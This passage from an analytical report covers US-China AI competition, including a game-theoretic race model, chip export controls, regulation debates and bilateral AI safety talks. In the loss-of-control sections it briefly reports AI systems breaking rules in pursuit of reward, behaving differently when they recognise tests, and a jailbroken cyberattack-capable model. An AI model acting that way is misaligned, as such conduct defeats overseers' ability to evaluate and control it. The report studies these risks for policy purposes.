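CoCom's members faced a common enemy with an army in central Europe, and in the early years Congress could threaten to cut off their aid. They also traded little with the Soviet Union, so they lost little by restricting that trade. China is the largest trading partner of Japan, South Korea and Australia, all founding members of Pax Silica, and their companies would lose far more by pulling back from China. The Atlantic Council adds that partners must see some benefit that will last beyond the next three years, since a new American president could abandon Pax Silica as easily as Trump abandoned the diffusion rule.

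## Whether racing makes AI more dangerous

Competition could make AI more dangerous even if the United States and its partners keep China behind. A developer that fears being overtaken has a reason to cut its safety tests short, and a government with the same fear has a reason to let it. If the resulting AI escaped human control, it would matter little which country had built it.

### A model of the race

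Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this worry into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and µ (mu).
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions cost speed.
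4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

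Suppose µ is 1, an American team has a capability of 0.8, a Chinese team has 0.5, and both know these figures. At e = 1, the Chinese team would drop every precaution rather than lose, which would give it a score of 0.5. To win, the American team can therefore set its safety level no higher than 0.3, because 0.8 − 0.3 is also 0.5. It wins at that level, but with a 70% chance of disaster.

At e = 0.5, the American team can raise its safety level to 0.6, which lowers the risk of disaster to 40%. To win, the Chinese team would have to cut its own safety level to just under 0.3, leaving it with about a 30% chance of success. It would do equally well by losing, because it values an American success half as much as its own and that success has a 60% chance. When teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to 1.

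Averaging over all possible capabilities, with µ still at 1, gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everybody's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Less enmity (e) between teams reduces the risk. So does a higher µ, which means that skill matters more and cutting corners gains a team little. Extra teams usually add to the risk, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

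Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team without this information has no particular reason to take risks, but it gains one if it learns that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. This complicates the case for public tests of AI, since the same tests that reveal dangers also show developers how close their rivals are.

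### How well the model fits

Some of the assumptions fit the current race. Losing control of an AI system could hurt everyone, and safety work takes researchers and compute that a developer could use to move faster. Public tests also give American and Chinese developers a fair idea of each other's capabilities, though not of unreleased models.

The assumption of a single race with one winner is more doubtful. Developers release new AI systems every few months and can learn from failures that fall short of disaster. If the race has no finish line, they also have less to gain from one reckless gamble. The model treats safety only as a disadvantage and leaves out the possibility that one team finds a method that makes every team's AI safer.

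Unlike a single team, a government can also make all its companies take the same precautions, so that none loses ground at home by being careful. Enmity also varies between rivals. The US government may regard a Chinese victory as a catastrophe, while an American company may worry more about losing customers to another American company. The percentages are therefore useless as forecasts, but the relation between a lead and enmity helps in thinking about chip controls, which probably increase both.

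### Chip controls and the security dilemma

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz named a common problem between states the "security dilemma". One state arms to protect itself, its neighbour sees a threat and arms too, and both end up less safe. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI chips are hard to classify as defensive or offensive because the same chips can train a model for hospitals or one for planning missile strikes.

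American officials describe the chip controls as a way to keep advanced AI from the Chinese army. Chinese officials can see them as an attempt to hold back China's whole economy and secure American military superiority. China has responded by building up its own chip industry and threatening to restrict rare earth exports. Although each government can sincerely call its own steps defensive, American officials can take both of China's responses as preparations for a conflict, which strengthens the case for tighter controls.

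In the race model, a lead of 0.3 with enmity of 0.5 gives the leader a safety level of 0.6. If chip controls extended the lead to 0.4 but raised enmity to 0.8, the leader's safety level would fall to 0.5 despite its larger lead. The controls make the leader more careful only if they increase its lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity, and nobody can measure either well enough to know whether they do.

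Export controls could also make a war over Taiwan more likely, because China has less to lose from the destruction of TSMC's factories if it can't buy their best chips. But the security dilemma explains a conflict only to the extent that both sides mainly want to be safe. If Beijing intends to take Taiwan by force whatever Washington does, reassuring it would achieve little, and withholding chips might help.

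### Defeat, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues warn that a race to superintelligence could end badly for the United States: China could win, the rivalry could lead to war, or humans could lose control of the AI. They offer little evidence that China would win, except that nobody can guarantee an American victory, and China's shortage of chips makes a Chinese win less likely for now.

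Their argument about war rests mostly on history. States that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage have sometimes attacked first. AI also makes the balance of power harder to judge, so both sides might expect to win. In a fast-moving crisis, leaders might leave more decisions to machines. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating a nuclear launch.

Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear power's data centres over apparently harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and it might take similar risks if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

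The evidence on loss of control is more recent. Developers train models partly by rewarding good results, which doesn't reveal why a model behaves well. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. Models can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour in response. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

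Racing could make model misbehaviour worse by leaving less time for safety research and making developers more secretive. When many developers are working on the same technology, the least cautious can also decide the outcome for everyone. These mechanisms are plausible, but the misbehaviour is weak evidence for them. It shows that developers can't yet fully control their models, but there are no comparable models developed without competition to show whether racing contributes.

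### Whether race arguments weaken regulation

Governments could counter some of this pressure with safety rules, unless the race persuades them not to. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, gives the name "Regulation Sacrifice" to the belief that a country should win first and regulate later. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that this makes sense only if all three of these claims are true:

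- A lead gained through extra speed will last.
- Safety rules slow developers down enough to matter.
- Being first adds more to national security than lightly regulated AI takes away.

Abiri counters the claim about lasting leads with a public ranking on which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On a mathematics test, the gap fell from 24.3 points to 1.6 during 2024. Tests like these exaggerate the convergence because any gap shrinks as both models approach full marks. Chinese models were still months behind in 2026. But followers do benefit from falling costs. The price of using a model of a given ability fell 280-fold in about two years.

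Abiri thinks clear rules can speed up development, because companies invest more readily when they know what they are liable for. Much of the research behind this claim concerns environmental regulation and may not apply to AI, because a three-month delay matters little to a car maker meeting an emissions limit but could use up much of an AI developer's lead.

On security, Abiri expects weak rules to leave countries more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation, then to biological weapons made by small groups with AI's help, and eventually to AI that nobody can control. Abiri also argues that rivals would have the same dangerous capabilities within months anyway. But if capabilities spread that quickly, strict American rules would give Americans limited protection from Chinese open-weight models.

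The record of lawmaking partly supports Abiri. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had made developers report safety tests of their largest models. The White House called the order's requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. That May the House passed the ten-year ban on state AI laws that lobbyists had tied to beating China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

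Opponents of California's SB 1047 had also used the China argument, although the governor gave other reasons when he vetoed the bill in 2024. A year later the state enacted a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The China argument seems to have helped weaken or delay rules without preventing them altogether.

China has made similar compromises. Its draft rules for generative AI would have required a licence before release. The final version of July 2023 dropped the licence but kept security assessments and the requirement that models respect "core socialist values". Abiri suspects that competition with the United States influenced the change, but admits that the evidence is circumstantial because the Chinese government debates its rules in private.

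The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 fits less well with the idea that racing governments won't restrain their own companies. The US administration was willing to halt some of the country's best models even though it spoke constantly of beating China.

The government acted, though, in response to the jailbreak of a model skilled at cyberattacks, which even a government intent on winning the race would have reason to worry about. Officials also acted case by case, without a law specifying in advance what developers must test. The episode suggests that race arguments are more effective against general rules than against emergency measures.

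### The case for a secure lead

Supporters of an American lead reply that a lead gives the country time to be cautious. Rendall and colleagues quote the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A country that is a year ahead, unlike one that is a week ahead, can spend six months on safety and still finish first. The race model supports this, since the winner's safety level rises in proportion to its lead.

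The argument is strongest for someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be much worse than an American one. Suppose that American developers who race have a 90% chance of finishing first and a 20% risk of disaster if they do. Slowing down halves that risk, but if their lead is narrow, it also cuts their chance of finishing first to 60%. A Chinese victory carries a 30% risk of disaster. These figures are invented, but they show how the argument works:

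| American choice | Chance of disaster | Chance that China wins without a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 21% | 7% |
| Slow down with a narrow lead | 18% | 28% |
| Slow down with a secure lead | 12% | 7% |

If the US has only a narrow lead, slowing down makes disaster slightly less likely but a Chinese victory much more likely. Anyone who thinks such a victory would be at least a seventh as bad as a disaster would rather race. A secure lead removes this dilemma, because the US can slow down without giving China a better chance of winning.

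Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent and hoped that Washington could use its lead to negotiate an international safety regime. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, makes the more immediate argument that the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

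Rendall and colleagues consider the fear of permanent totalitarian rule reasonable but point out that an American monopoly could help a dictator in the United States. They also doubt that China would wait quietly while the United States built superintelligence, or accept American terms afterwards. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected American terms even though it had no atomic bomb.

### When a leader would slow down

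A leader has to know how far ahead it is before it can safely give up part of its lead. DeepSeek's V4 looked either two or eight months behind, depending on who chose the tests. A leader planning for the worst would assume two months, which leaves little time for safety work.

A seven-month national lead over China doesn't let any one American developer pause for seven months, because its closest competitors are mostly other American developers. If Anthropic paused for three months, OpenAI might overtake it. To use the lead this way, the companies would have to pause together, either by agreement or because the government made them.

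Even then, the leader might prefer to use its lead for something other than safety. In the race model, a team wants only to be first with an AI that works safely, so it spends any spare lead on precautions. A real company can use that time to win customers, and a government can use it to gain military power. The United States kept building atomic bombs during its nuclear monopoly and had more than 150 by the end of 1949. The comparison is imperfect because an extra bomb, unlike an AI, couldn't escape its makers' control.

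Washington would probably need a clear warning. It reacted within days to the June 2026 jailbreak, which somebody had demonstrated. Signs that a model has the wrong goals may be much less clear, especially if the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about this kind of danger.

AI that sped up its own development would also make the leader lose more by pausing, just when a pause was most useful. Each month of research would then bring larger gains than before, and the leader would give them up while its rival kept working. An agreement that both sides slow down would reduce that loss, provided each could check that the other was complying.

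### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to resume talks after Trump's visit to China in May 2026.

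The US and China held the first round of talks in September, even as Trump publicly rejected AI guardrails, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Washington had wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). Officials also proposed notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security, according to Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

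When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold another exchange by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the governments would also speed up work on military crisis communications, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. It is unclear whether the November exchange took place.

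An incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent attacked a Chinese power station without orders, Washington could tell Beijing that it had not authorised the attack. This would help only if Beijing believed the message, and the channel would not limit what either country builds.

At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed AI should not launch major military operations unless a human is involved. This agreement is broader than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but Bessent described no way to verify it and said competition would continue.

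According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the countries' trade negotiators now coordinate most of the AI talks, which are likely to lean towards practical matters such as export controls. This could allow Washington to relax some controls in return for safety commitments, but it could also mean that the next tariff dispute halts the safety talks.

Rendall and colleagues recommend starting with shared safety research, because neither country gains if the other loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing AI safety methods would not require either side to trust the other's promises or give up its lead, as long as the methods did not also make models more capable. Trump and Xi are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit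 in Miami, and tariffs are among the main issues they have yet to settle.
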